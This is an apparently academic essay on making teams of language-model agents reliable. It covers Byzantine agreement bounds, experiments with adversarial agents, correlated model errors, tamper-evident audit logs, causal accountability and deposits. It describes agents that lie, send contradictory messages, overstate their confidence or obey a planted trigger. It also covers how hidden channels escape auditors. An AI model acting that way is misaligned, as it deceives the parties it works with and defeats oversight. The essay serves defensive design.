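Some theories tolerate wrong suspicions that a participant has stopped. Barwell and colleagues cite one, a 2021 system by Viering, Hu and colleagues, which requires certain participants to be reliable. *A Session Type System for Asynchronous Unreliable Broadcast Communication* (Kouzapas, Gutkovas and colleagues, 2019) covers wireless networks in which no node can know whether a peer can continue. A node waiting with an empty queue may give up at any time and use a default value. Each message carries a counter with its position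 in the session, and a node drops any message whose position doesn't match its own, so a late message can't disrupt a later step. In the purchase example, the counter would make S drop the late paid message, but it would not return B's money.

Timeouts are especially hard to set for language-model agents because the same agent may answer one request in seconds and take many minutes on another that needs a long text or several tool calls. A short timeout will treat slow answers as crashes, while a long one will leave B and S waiting after a real crash.

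The program around the model can help by sending regular signs of life while the model works. These are messages too, so the protocol has to include them. After B has paid, it could continue like this:

```
loop:  P -> S : { working.       S -> B : working
                                 repeat,
                  paid(amount).  S -> B : receipt(text)
                                 end,
                  crash.         S -> B : failed
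                                 end }
```

S has to forward each working message to B. Otherwise B has nothing to do in that branch while it receives a message in the others, so projection fails. The timeout now has to cover only the interval between messages, which an ordinary program can keep short and regular.

But these messages show only that the program is running. If the model inside it never produces an answer, P can send `working` forever without B ever receiving a receipt. The run still satisfies the liveness theorem, because every participant that waits for a message gets one. Preventing such a run requires a limit on the number of rounds or a deadline for the whole payment.

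### Participants that keep talking

All these theorems assume that a participant follows its local type until it stops. They do not cover a participant that keeps sending messages but lies. If the bank declines the transfer and P reports paid anyway, S takes the normal branch and sends a receipt.

The crash branch also fails to handle conflicting messages. Suppose B sends accept to S but cancel to P. S waits forever for P, because P has not crashed and an accurate detector therefore reports nothing. A timeout would end the wait, but S would wrongly conclude that P had crashed.

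A monitor could turn some deviations into crashes by cutting a participant off after its first illegal message and reporting it as stopped. The others could then use their crash branches, although combining monitoring with crash handling would need its own proof. Monitoring would not help with P's false report, or with B's contradiction if B's messages went unmonitored. S and P would then have to compare what B told them, and either of them might also be lying.

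## Agreement when some agents behave arbitrarily

With only three participants, S and P gain nothing by comparing what B told them. Suppose B tells S that it accepts the quote and tells P that it cancels, and P truthfully reports the cancellation to S. S would see the same messages if B had told both of them that it accepts and P were lying. In that case B would be compliant, and S would have to go along with the acceptance. Since S can't tell the two cases apart, it goes along with the acceptance in both. P reasons the same way, knowing that S might be lying, and goes along with the cancellation, so two compliant participants act on opposite decisions.

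Computer scientists call the underlying problem *Byzantine agreement*. A group of $n$ participants, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, has to reach a common decision with three properties:

- *Agreement*: no two compliant participants decide differently.
- *Validity*: if all compliant participants start with the same value, they decide on that value. If the value comes from a single sender, as it does from B, and the sender is compliant, the others decide on what it sent.
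- *Termination*: every compliant participant eventually decides.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that three participants cannot solve this problem if one of them may be Byzantine, however many questions they ask each other. (Signatures change the situation, because P could then show S the message that B signed.)

### Why one deviator requires four participants

In larger groups, a participant can adopt a decision once enough others have backed it. Such a set of backers is called a *quorum*. Up to $f$ of the $n$ participants may never reply, so nobody can safely wait for more than $n-f$ replies.

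The danger is that one quorum backs acceptance while another backs cancellation. Two quorums of $n-f$ members drawn from $n$ participants must share at least

$$
(n-f)+(n-f)-n = n-2f
$$

members. A Byzantine member can back both decisions, but a compliant one backs only one. The two quorums therefore cannot both form if their overlap is sure to contain a compliant member, which requires

$$
n-2f > f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \geq 3f+1 .
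$$

| Participants $n$ | Byzantine $f$ | Quorum $n-f$ | Smallest overlap $n-2f$ | Larger than $f$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | No |

In the purchase, B and S form a quorum of two for acceptance, and B and P form another for cancellation. The two quorums share only B, which is lying. Adding an auditor as a fourth participant raises the quorum to three. B then needs the auditor's support for both decisions, but a compliant auditor supports only one.

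The bound also assumes that every participant can communicate directly with every other. For other networks, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites the further requirement that $f < \kappa/2$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest number of participants whose removal can cut the network in two. Many teams of language-model agents send all their messages through one coordinator. Removing the coordinator disconnects the other agents, so $\kappa = 1$ and the team cannot tolerate even one Byzantine member, however large it is.

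### What timing adds

A network is *synchronous* if every message arrives within a known time. Participants can then work in rounds, treat a missing message as a fault, and finish by a known time. Exact agreement with up to $f$ deviators takes at least $f+1$ rounds, so a group that tolerates two deviators needs at least three. Synchrony does not lower the number of participants needed. Anand and Pappas state the $3f+1$ bound for synchronous networks in which receivers know who sent each message.

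Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if message delays have no limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee termination, even if the only possible fault is a single crash. Practical protocols usually assume *partial synchrony*, meaning that messages eventually start to arrive on time, though nobody knows when. Agreement holds throughout because the overlap between quorums doesn't depend on time, and only termination has to wait until messages arrive on time. A timeout that is too short therefore delays the decision without causing agents to reach different decisions, whereas S's early timeout on a slow P left B with a payment and no receipt.

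In a protocol that works in rounds, a language-model agent that answers too late counts towards $f$ even if its answer is correct.

### Language models that try to agree on a number

All these results show that a suitable protocol exists, but not that a group of agents will find one when prompted to agree.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether agents can agree when some behave arbitrarily, using a simple game. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer any particular number. In every round it broadcasts a number with a short justification, reads what the others sent, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is valid if all compliant agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

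If every agent complies, an ordinary program can solve this in one round, for instance by always taking the smallest number. Agents built on the models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 such runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. Qwen3-14B's rate also fell, from 75.4% to 59.1%, when the prompt warned that Byzantine agents might be present, though none were.

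Berdoz and colleagues then grouped eight compliant Qwen3-14B agents with one to four agents instructed to prevent agreement. Even one of these agents was enough to make agreement collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result.

These deviators were weaker than the theory allows, since each had to send the same message to everyone. With up to three of them, the group also satisfied $n \geq 3f+1$. But the prompt may have caused some of the failures. Compliant agents first read that *all* agents must propose the same value to win, and a single deviator can prevent this forever by refusing. They later read, correctly, that only the compliant agents had to match. The eight compliant agents always had enough votes to end the game on their own, but an agent that followed the first instruction would never have voted to stop. The study does not isolate the effect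 of this wording.

The validity rule is also stricter than the classical one, and no protocol could guarantee it. Suppose nine compliant agents start with different numbers and settle on the number that one of them, X, started with. Now suppose X is Byzantine but behaves exactly as before. The others receive the same messages and settle on the same number, which is now invalid because no compliant agent started with it. This has little effect on the results because few runs ended in an invalid agreement.

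Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and counted any common number as success. They used 15 compliant agents and varied the number of deviators. The classical bound allows up to 7 deviators, for a total of 22 agents, since $22 \geq 3 \times 7 + 1$, but agreement often failed with far fewer deviators.

They then added a filter from classical consensus theory. Before each agent sees the proposals, the filter sorts them and removes the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest. If at most $f$ agents are Byzantine, every remaining number is within the range of the compliant agents' proposals. The table shows how often the agents agreed at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

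| Temperature | No deviators | 2 deviators | 2, with filter | 4 deviators | 4, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With 6 deviators, which is still within the bound, agents without the filter failed in every run, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The filter also doesn't have to be set to the exact number of deviators. When Anand and Pappas set it to remove six values from each end, the agents agreed in every run with 0, 2 or 4 deviators.

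The filter worked even beyond the bound, but only because the deviators were told to push towards 0 or 50, and the filter removes exactly those values. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer deviator could propose numbers inside the compliant range. The classical proof covers agents that compute their next number from the filtered values by a fixed rule. Here a language model chose the number, so the near-perfect results are experimental and not guaranteed by the proof.

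Anand and Pappas also tested the filter on a sparser network, where it was less useful. They checked by exhaustive search that this network met the relevant classical condition for up to four deviators. Within that limit, the agents mostly agreed without the filter, and it added little.

### The claim that groups tolerate six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents stay reliable when 85.7% of them (six out of seven) are malicious, often exceeding the classical bound. Classical agreement with six deviating agents would require a group of at least 19.

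The task was different, however. The agents answered school mathematics questions and questions that test whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the group succeeded if its answer was correct. In the first experiments, the "malicious" agents were simply a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, working alongside one GPT-4o-mini agent. In the listed prompts, both models are told to solve the problem, and neither is told to give a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong.

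The weak agents were still often right. In the fully connected group, 62.9% of the agents' first answers to the mathematics questions were correct. If the one strong agent was always right, it accounts for 14.3 percentage points, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right about 57% of the time before the agents exchanged any messages. The group's final answer was correct on 90% of those questions. On the other task, where first answers were much worse, the group's final accuracy ranged from 10% to 90% depending on how the agents were connected.

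Zheng and colleagues also propose a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In a fully connected group of seven using the most successful version, only the one compliant agent was right at first, but all seven ended with the correct answer. This version estimates confidence from each model's internal activations, using a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers. It therefore assumes that a trusted party can inspect the activations of every agent, including the malicious ones. The other version asks each agent to state its own confidence, which a malicious agent can misreport.

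In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial agents that replayed a weaker model's answers and always claimed 100% confidence. With one such agent in a fully connected group of seven, average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under the method that relies on self-reported confidence. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, solved every problem in a mathematics competition on their own, but got only 10% right after exchanging answers with three adversarial agents.

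In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It then drops up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. Average accuracy on the commonsense questions stayed at 69.5%, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents were right on 93% of the competition problems. The 93% is still worse than the result without discussion, because all four compliant agents had solved every problem alone, so a simple vote on the first answers would have been correct each time, by at least four to three.

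The method comes with a condition on the network. A network is *r-robust* if, for any two separate groups of agents within it, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. Lee and colleagues require $(F+1)$-robustness and assume that no reliable agent has more than $F$ unreliable neighbours. They derive two guarantees from this:

- After filtering, a reliable agent still has at least one neighbour's answer. Every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer.
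- Filtering never splits the network into parts that information cannot cross. At least one agent can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

Neither guarantee ensures that the agents will agree or answer correctly. The scores come from a language model, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one. They tested only groups of seven and nine agents, with one kind of adversarial behaviour.

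### Agreement and correct answers are different goals

The four studies use the word "Byzantine" for quite different agents and measure different kinds of success.

| Study | What the deviators do | What counts as success | Within $n \geq 3f+1$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Try to prevent agreement | Compliant agents hold the same number, and one of them started with it | With 1 to 3 deviators, yes; with 4, no |
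| Anand and Pappas | Push towards 0 or 50 | Compliant agents hold the same number | With up to 7 deviators, yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answer as well as a weaker model can | The group's answer is correct | No, 6 of 7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Replay a weaker model's answers and claim full confidence | Compliant agents' answers are correct | No, 3 of 7 counting weak agents |

When agents must agree on an arbitrary number, none of them can work it out alone. Each has to learn what the others will choose, and a deviating agent can interfere with that. Compliant agents that can each find the one correct answer to a question will agree on it without exchanging messages, whatever the others do. This holds even if six of seven agents are malicious, although agreement among compliant agents is trivial in that case because only one is left.

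The 2025 result therefore doesn't contradict the $3f+1$ bound. It would help the purchase agents check whether 12 items at €10 cost €120, but not settle whether B accepted the quote, because S and P cannot work out B's choice by reasoning.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, describe a group of agents that reviews a request to give a service account write access to a live system. Every agent signs its vote, answers on time and tells everyone the same thing. They approve the request, although it breaks the rule that keeps the system isolated. He and Yu prove that this can happen with no Byzantine agents, in a protocol that satisfies agreement and termination. They also prove that no rule based only on who voted for what can prevent it, unless something limits how many agents make the same mistake or somebody supplies independent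 evidence.

Votes from mistaken agents add to those from Byzantine ones. In a group of seven with two Byzantine members and a quorum of five, a bad proposal passes if three compliant agents wrongly approve it. With a quorum of six, it would pass only if a fourth also did, but the two Byzantine agents could then block every decision by not voting.

### When more than f agents deviate together

The theorems assume that at most $f$ participants are Byzantine, and nothing in a protocol enforces that limit. Suppose each of seven agents has a 5% chance of deviating in a given run, and the group tolerates two. If the agents deviate independently,

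$$
P(\text{more than 2 deviate}) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{7}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{\,7-k} \approx 0.4\% .
$$

Now suppose all seven agents use the same model, and one trigger, such as a sentence in a document they all read, makes that model deviate. If the trigger occurs in 5% of runs, all seven deviate together in 5% of runs. Adding agents doesn't reduce this risk. With 13 agents and $f=4$, it stays at 5%, whereas the risk from independent deviations falls to about 0.03%. He and Yu prove more generally that if a hidden event makes enough copies of a model approve the same bad proposal for it to pass the vote, the proposal passes at least as often as the event occurs.

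Using several models helps only if no single model supplies more than $f$ of the agents. The table gives the risk for seven agents with $f=2$, assuming that each model has its own trigger and that each trigger occurs independently in 5% of runs.

| Models behind the seven agents | Chance that more than two deviate |
|---|---|
| One model for all seven | 5% |
| Two models, with 4 and 3 agents | 9.8% |
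| Four models, with 2, 2, 2 and 1 agents | 1.4% |
| Seven models, with 1 agent each | 0.4% |

Two models are worse than one here because either trigger alone breaks the limit.

Real models are unlikely to do as well as the last two rows, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's older finding that independently written programs can fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests and found that when two models are both wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. This was more common for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

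Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of $k$ models into an effective number of independent votes:

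$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2
$$

At this correlation, adding more models would not bring the total above about 2.6, however many were added. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about 9% of the time.

Newer models make fewer errors, but their errors are more correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, the three models count as 1.4 independent votes. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did. The leading models' errors had a correlation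 of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, but adding weaker models to gain independence lowered accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5% by majority vote, while the three leading models reached 93.3%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

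Some pairs of models are more independent than others, and a designer can look for those pairs. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. The most different pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

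None of these figures can simply replace the 5% in the calculation above. The studies measured wrong answers on tests, and a model can answer wrongly while following a message protocol perfectly. An average correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often more than $f$ agents fail at once. He and Yu note that two groups with the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often many members fail together. To estimate that risk, an operator has to count such joint failures directly, which takes a lot of data if they are rare.

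Agents can also fail together because they rely on the same information, even if their models have nothing in common. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count the smallest number of faulty sources that could mislead enough agents to approve an action. If three of five reviewers read the same outdated data feed and three votes are enough, the number is one. They prove that this number can stay at one however large the group is, and that adding reviewers without raising the required number of votes never increases it. The count includes only the sources the designer has listed, so an overlooked shared database makes a group look safer than it is.

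In the purchase, suppose S ships only after S, the auditor and a third checker all confirm B's payment, and all three rely on P's report. One false report from P can then mislead them all. Adding a fourth checker that reads the same report would not help, but if the auditor checked the seller's bank account instead, P's false report alone could no longer get the goods shipped.

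## Proving misbehaviour to a third party

If B tells S that it accepts the quote but tells P that it cancels, P can show S the cancellation, provided B signed it. S then doesn't have to take P's word for what B said, because only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature with it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. S and P could also take both messages to an insurer or a court that saw none of the conversation.

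A signature on a single message is not always enough to prove misbehaviour. If S sends its receipt before P has reported the payment, the receipt is validly signed and looks exactly like a timely one. To prove the deviation, an outsider needs a record of what S had received when it sent the receipt, and S must not be able to rewrite that record.

### Logs that their owners cannot rewrite

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system that produces such records without a trusted monitor. Each participant keeps a log of every message it sends and receives. Entry $k$ has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ (such as send or receive), a content $c_k$ and a hash

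$$
h_k = H(h_{k-1}\,\|\,s_k\,\|\,t_k\,\|\,H(c_k))
$$

where $\|$ joins pieces of data together. The function $H$ turns any data into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. Each hash depends on the one before it, so a change to one entry changes all the later hashes.

When S sends a message, it attaches its signature on $(s_k, h_k)$, called an *authenticator*. This commits S to that entry and everything before it. The receiver logs the message and returns its own authenticator. An entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator, so S can't invent a payment report from P. S also can't later move P's real report ahead of the receipt, because the authenticator that B received with the receipt already commits S to the earlier part of the log.

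An authenticator also covers the message's recipient and its place in the log. Plain signatures cover neither, so one process can reuse another's signed message and get the signer blamed, as Jia and colleagues showed.

### Witnesses and replay

Each participant has a set of *witnesses*, which are other participants that check its log. They check S as follows:

1. Everyone who receives an authenticator from S forwards it to S's witnesses.
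2. Each witness asks S for the log entries that these authenticators cover, recalculates the hashes and compares them.
3. The witness starts a copy of the program that S is supposed to run, feeds it the inputs from the log, and compares its outputs with those in the log.
4. If the hashes or outputs differ, the witness passes on the authenticators and the relevant part of the log, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

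The early receipt fails at step 3. After the request, the quote and the acceptance, the reference program waits for `paid`, but the next entry in S's log is a receipt.

B cannot hide its contradiction by keeping either one log or two. If it enters both accept and cancel in one log, the replay shows that the reference program never sends cancel after accept. If it keeps separate logs for S and P, its witnesses receive authenticators from both and ask for a single log containing them all, which B cannot produce.

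### Exposure and suspicion

A participant can also refuse to answer its witnesses. PeerReview therefore distinguishes *exposure*, which is transferable proof that a participant misbehaved, from *suspicion*, which means that it has not acknowledged a message or answered a request. Suspicion ends when the participant answers. Haeberlen and colleagues prove two properties:

- *Completeness*: suppose a participant sends a message that its program could not have sent, or keeps inconsistent logs, and the effects reach a compliant participant. Every compliant participant then eventually exposes, or suspects forever, at least one faulty participant involved. They also suspect forever anyone who never acknowledges a compliant participant's message.
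- *Accuracy*: no compliant participant ever exposes another compliant participant or suspects it forever.

The proofs assume secure signatures and hashes, and a network that eventually delivers messages between compliant participants if they keep resending them. The replayed program must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Every participant must either be compliant or have at least one compliant witness.

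The last condition is much weaker than the $n \geq 3f+1$ needed for agreement. If S and P are B's witnesses, only one of them has to be compliant. But PeerReview identifies a culprit only after a compliant participant has been affected, while agreement protocols prevent the wrong decision. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that this is too late when the damage is irreversible, such as when a cash machine pays out money it shouldn't.

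For the purchase, the logs give these results, assuming that participants answer their witnesses when they can:

| Deviation | Result |
|---|---|
| S sends the receipt before paid | Exposure |
| B tells S accept and P cancel | Exposure |
| P crashes | Suspicion |
| B accepts and never pays | At most suspicion, since B's log ends at accept and pay could still follow |
| P reports a payment that the bank declined | None, unless the bank signs its answers |
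| B and S settle the sale by email | None |

Haeberlen and colleagues compare false reports like P's to those of a faulty weather station that records a light breeze as a gale. Only information from elsewhere, such as a satellite image, can reveal the error.

*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009), by two of the three PeerReview researchers, describes a general limit on detecting faults. If signed messages are the only evidence, a system can detect just two kinds of fault: sending a message that a compliant participant would not send, and failing to send one that it would. In all other cases, the evidence is consistent with every suspect having complied. Even a detectable fault may not be traceable to one participant. In the paper's example, F and H should each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D should send the sum to K. If K receives 23, at least one of D, F and H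 is faulty, but K can't tell which.

Witnesses are also expensive. With 1,000 participants of which 10% are faulty, each needs 100 witnesses to be certain that its witnesses and itself are not all faulty. The number of messages per participant then grows with the square of the group's size, which limits PeerReview to a few hundred participants. Accepting a small risk $P_f$ that somebody has only faulty witnesses reduces the cost greatly. For $N$ participants, a faulty fraction $\varphi$ and $\psi$ witnesses each, the requirement is

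$$
1-(1-\varphi^{\psi})^{N} \leq P_f .
$$

In the same group of 1,000, eight witnesses each keep the risk below one in 100,000.

### Auditing an agent whose outputs are random

A language model's outputs are usually random, so it may accept a quote in one run and reject the same quote in the next. In that case, a difference between the replay and the log does not prove that the agent misbehaved.

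An operator could make the model's output reproducible by logging the model's version, its settings and the random seed. The witness would then need access to the same model and software that gives exactly the same results, because small rounding differences can change a word. An agent free to choose its seed could try many and log the one that produced the answer it wanted, so somebody else would have to fix the seed in advance.

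It is easier to replay only the ordinary program around the model and treat each model output as an input to that program. PeerReview allows this split, since it leaves parts of a participant outside the replayed program. The replay can show whether the program sent the model's decision correctly to both S and P, but not whether the decision was sensible or whether the model produced the logged output.

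Auditors can also check the log against rules instead of a program, as in CATS, an earlier storage system that Haeberlen and colleagues mention. For the purchase, S's local type already supplies the rules. An auditor who runs S's log through the monitor's automaton finds a receipt in state 3, where the type allows only paid. Random choices don't complicate this check, because B's type allows both accept and reject. However, the type also allows B to accept a ruinous price, which replaying a deterministic buyer could have caught.

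Explicit rules make more deviations provable. *LØ* (Nasrulin, Decouchant and colleagues, 2023) applies exposure and suspicion to blockchain miners, who normally choose which pending transactions to include and in what order. Nobody can prove that a miner manipulated the order if any order is allowed, so LØ imposes explicit rules, such as selecting transactions in the order received. Similarly, an auditor can check whether an agent followed an instruction never to accept a quote above €120, but not whether it followed an instruction to get a good deal.

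### Evidence after agreement has failed

Signed contradictions are also useful when more than $f$ participants deviate and an agreement protocol no longer guarantees agreement. Suppose an auditor A joins B, S and P, so that $n=4$ and $f=1$, but B and A both deviate. They send S a signed acceptance and P a signed cancellation. B, A and S then form a quorum for acceptance, while B, A and P form a quorum for cancellation. S and P decide differently, but when they compare the signatures behind their decisions, they find that B and A signed both.

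*Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) explains why conflicting decisions can generally be used to prove misbehaviour. Any two quorums share at least $f+1$ members, which normally prevents conflicting decisions. If two compliant participants still reach different decisions, every shared member must have backed both. Each decision must carry the signed acknowledgements that support it, so anyone who sees both sets can identify the culprits. The Polygraph protocol uses this idea to guarantee either agreement or proof of misbehaviour against at least $f+1$ Byzantine participants.

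Freitas de Souza and colleagues also let the system repair itself. They use *lattice agreement*, a weaker kind of agreement in which participants may learn different results as long as one includes the other. For example, the orders {laptop} and {laptop, mouse} are compatible, but {laptop} and {mouse} are not. If two clients learn incompatible results, the system proves which servers signed both, removes them and merges the results into {laptop, mouse}. The system needs no limit on message delays, but it needs a compliant majority of servers to keep working. It also assumes that clients may crash but don't deviate in other ways. Merging suits data that only accumulates. It would not help S if S had already shipped the goods for a sale that P had cancelled.

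### Everyone who deviated, or only those who caused the violation

PeerReview exposes provable deviations whether or not they did any harm. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, instead hold participants accountable only if their deviation caused a violation of a stated security property $\varphi$. A set $X$ of participants is a cause if it meets three conditions:

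- A violation occurred, and the members of $X$ deviated.
- If all other deviators had complied, the violation would still have occurred.
- No smaller set within $X$ meets both of these conditions.

For a run $t$ that violates $\varphi$, the correct verdict is the set of all such causes:

$$
\text{verdict}(t)=\{X \mid X \text{ is minimal such that } \exists t'.\; r(t,t') \land \text{corrupted}(t')=X \land t' \not\models \varphi\}
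$$

Here $t'$ is an alternative run in which only members of $X$ may deviate, and the relation $r$ determines which alternatives count. If $t$ does not violate $\varphi$, the verdict is empty.

In an example from Künnemann and colleagues, a hospital's computer carries out any signed request for patient records, although the rules forbid doctors to make certain exceptional requests. Two doctors, D1 and D2, each sign a forbidden request. Under the usual test for causation, D1 is a cause only if the violation would not have occurred without D1. It would still have occurred because of D2's request, so D1 is not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is D2. Under Künnemann and colleagues' definition, $\{D1\}$ and $\{D2\}$ are two separate causes, since either doctor's deviation was sufficient. If two people each reveal half of a secret, and neither half is useful alone, the only cause is the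 pair.

Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, take an example of a harmless deviation from the film *Flight*. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight, and the plane goes into a dive, but the dive happens because the maintenance staff had not replaced a faulty part. Datta and colleagues suggest that someone might lose their licence for deviating, while causing a fatal crash might lead to prison.

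Similarly, suppose that in the purchase S sends the receipt early, but B then pays as it should. PeerReview exposes S. If the property is only that nobody ends up with a receipt for a payment they never made, there is no violation, so the causal definition holds nobody accountable.

Datta and colleagues look for causes among the steps in a log. In their main example, a user checks a server's key with three notaries and trusts it if at least two vouch for it. All three falsely vouch for an attacker's key. The analysis finds three independent causes, one for each pair of notaries, because any two false statements were enough. The user also needed the third notary's reply to stop waiting, but the content of that reply made no difference. The causes also include steps by the user, who followed the protocol and sent its password to the attacker. A further analysis therefore has to clear compliant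 participants, and Datta and colleagues leave the details to future work.

One difficulty with the causal approach of Künnemann and colleagues is choosing $r$. Suppose the hospital also lets a doctor make an exceptional request with the chief's approval, and D1 and the chief collude to use this route. D1 could have made the request alone by the other route, so if $r$ allows that alternative, only D1 is to blame. Blaming both requires an $r$ that excludes runs in which the trusted computer handles the request differently. Künnemann and colleagues note that researchers on causality disagree about how to choose such alternatives, so the verdict depends partly on the model.

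Hidden channels are the strongest argument against trying to find every deviator. Suppose two corrupt participants exchange a secret through a hidden channel and otherwise follow the protocol. The judge sees the same messages as if they had complied, so any rule that accuses them of deviating would also accuse them when they had not. Morio and Künnemann (2020), in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, cite earlier researchers who conceded that an auditor can catch every deviator only by blaming everyone capable of deviating.

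Morio and Künnemann also criticise PeerReview for assuming that all communication is observable. This is partly unfair, because PeerReview promises to detect only deviations whose effects reach a compliant participant. The causal approach also needs observable evidence, so designers must ensure that nobody can cause a violation of the protocol without leaving a trace. Software can check whether a protocol meets this requirement. The 2018 method breaks each case study into 7 to 31 conditions, most of which take tenths of a second to verify. The 2020 version handles any number of participants with patterns such as "$x$ signed an exceptional request", which identify whoever matches $x$.

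An operator trying to repair a system also needs to know about harmless deviations, since the next one may do damage. Causation is a better basis for compensation or punishment, but only if somebody wrote down the violated property beforehand.

### Deposits and incentives

A platform can require each participant to pay a deposit $d$ and take it away if others expose that participant. Suppose deviating brings a gain $g$, which the participant keeps, and the probability of exposure is $q$. A risk-neutral participant, which considers only its average gain, has no reason to deviate if

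$$
g - qd < 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d > \frac{g}{q}.
$$

With $g=100$ and $q=0.2$, the deposit must exceed 500. If better auditing raises $q$ to 0.99, a deposit of just over 101 is enough.

The platform should not take a participant's deposit on suspicion alone, because a compliant participant with a slow connection could lose it. But if the platform takes deposits only after misbehaviour is proven, a deviator can keep its deposit by refusing to hand over its log. The platform could solve both problems by holding the deposit until the participant has answered every outstanding request. This would delay the refund for a slow participant and deny it to a deviator that never answers.

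The formula treats each participant separately, but several may deviate together. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2025) studies situations in which no player has a reason to deviate. In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known kind, no player can gain by deviating alone, but a player may still be able to harm others without harming itself. A *strong secure equilibrium* rules this out, even for groups, because any coalition that harms an outsider by deviating also harms one of its own members. Brice argues that this suits protocols among agents that do not trust each other. Deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium with given payoffs is PSPACE-complete even for parity games, a standard model of systems that run forever, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The guarantee also covers only the payoffs in the model. If S secretly compensates B for a lost deposit,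 B may no longer be worse off.

It is an open question whether AI agents respond to such penalties. The deposit belongs to the agent's owner, which gives the owner a reason to choose a better model or put stricter controls around it. But the model may ignore a warning about the deposit, or follow an attacker's instructions even though its owner will lose the deposit. Morio and Künnemann remark that detection is usually enough to deter misbehaviour, but they do not test this. Haeberlen and colleagues' examples of deterrence concern organisations that fear exclusion or embarrassment.

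### Message budgets for AI agents in MAGIQ

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for sessions between AI agents with different owners. An owner decides which agents its agent may contact, how many sessions it may hold, how many messages it may send in each, and how long it may stay active.

A chain of hashes enforces the message limit. For a limit of three messages, the agent picks a value $s_0$ and computes $s_1=H(s_0)$, $s_2=H(s_1)$ and $s_3=H(s_2)$. The owner's software signs $s_3$. The agent then reveals $s_2$ with its first message, $s_1$ with its second and $s_0$ with its third. Each time, the other agent applies $H$ to the revealed value and checks that the result matches the previous one. A fourth message would need a value that hashes to $s_0$, which nobody can feasibly find.

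Avizheh and colleagues state that the message limits hold if at least one of the two agents in a session is compliant, even if the other is corrupt, and that the session then lasts no longer than the compliant agent's time limit. They prove the system secure by showing that it behaves like an ideal version run by a trusted party, even when other protocols run alongside it. The limits do not restrict what the agents decide, so B could stay within them and still send accept to S and cancel to P.

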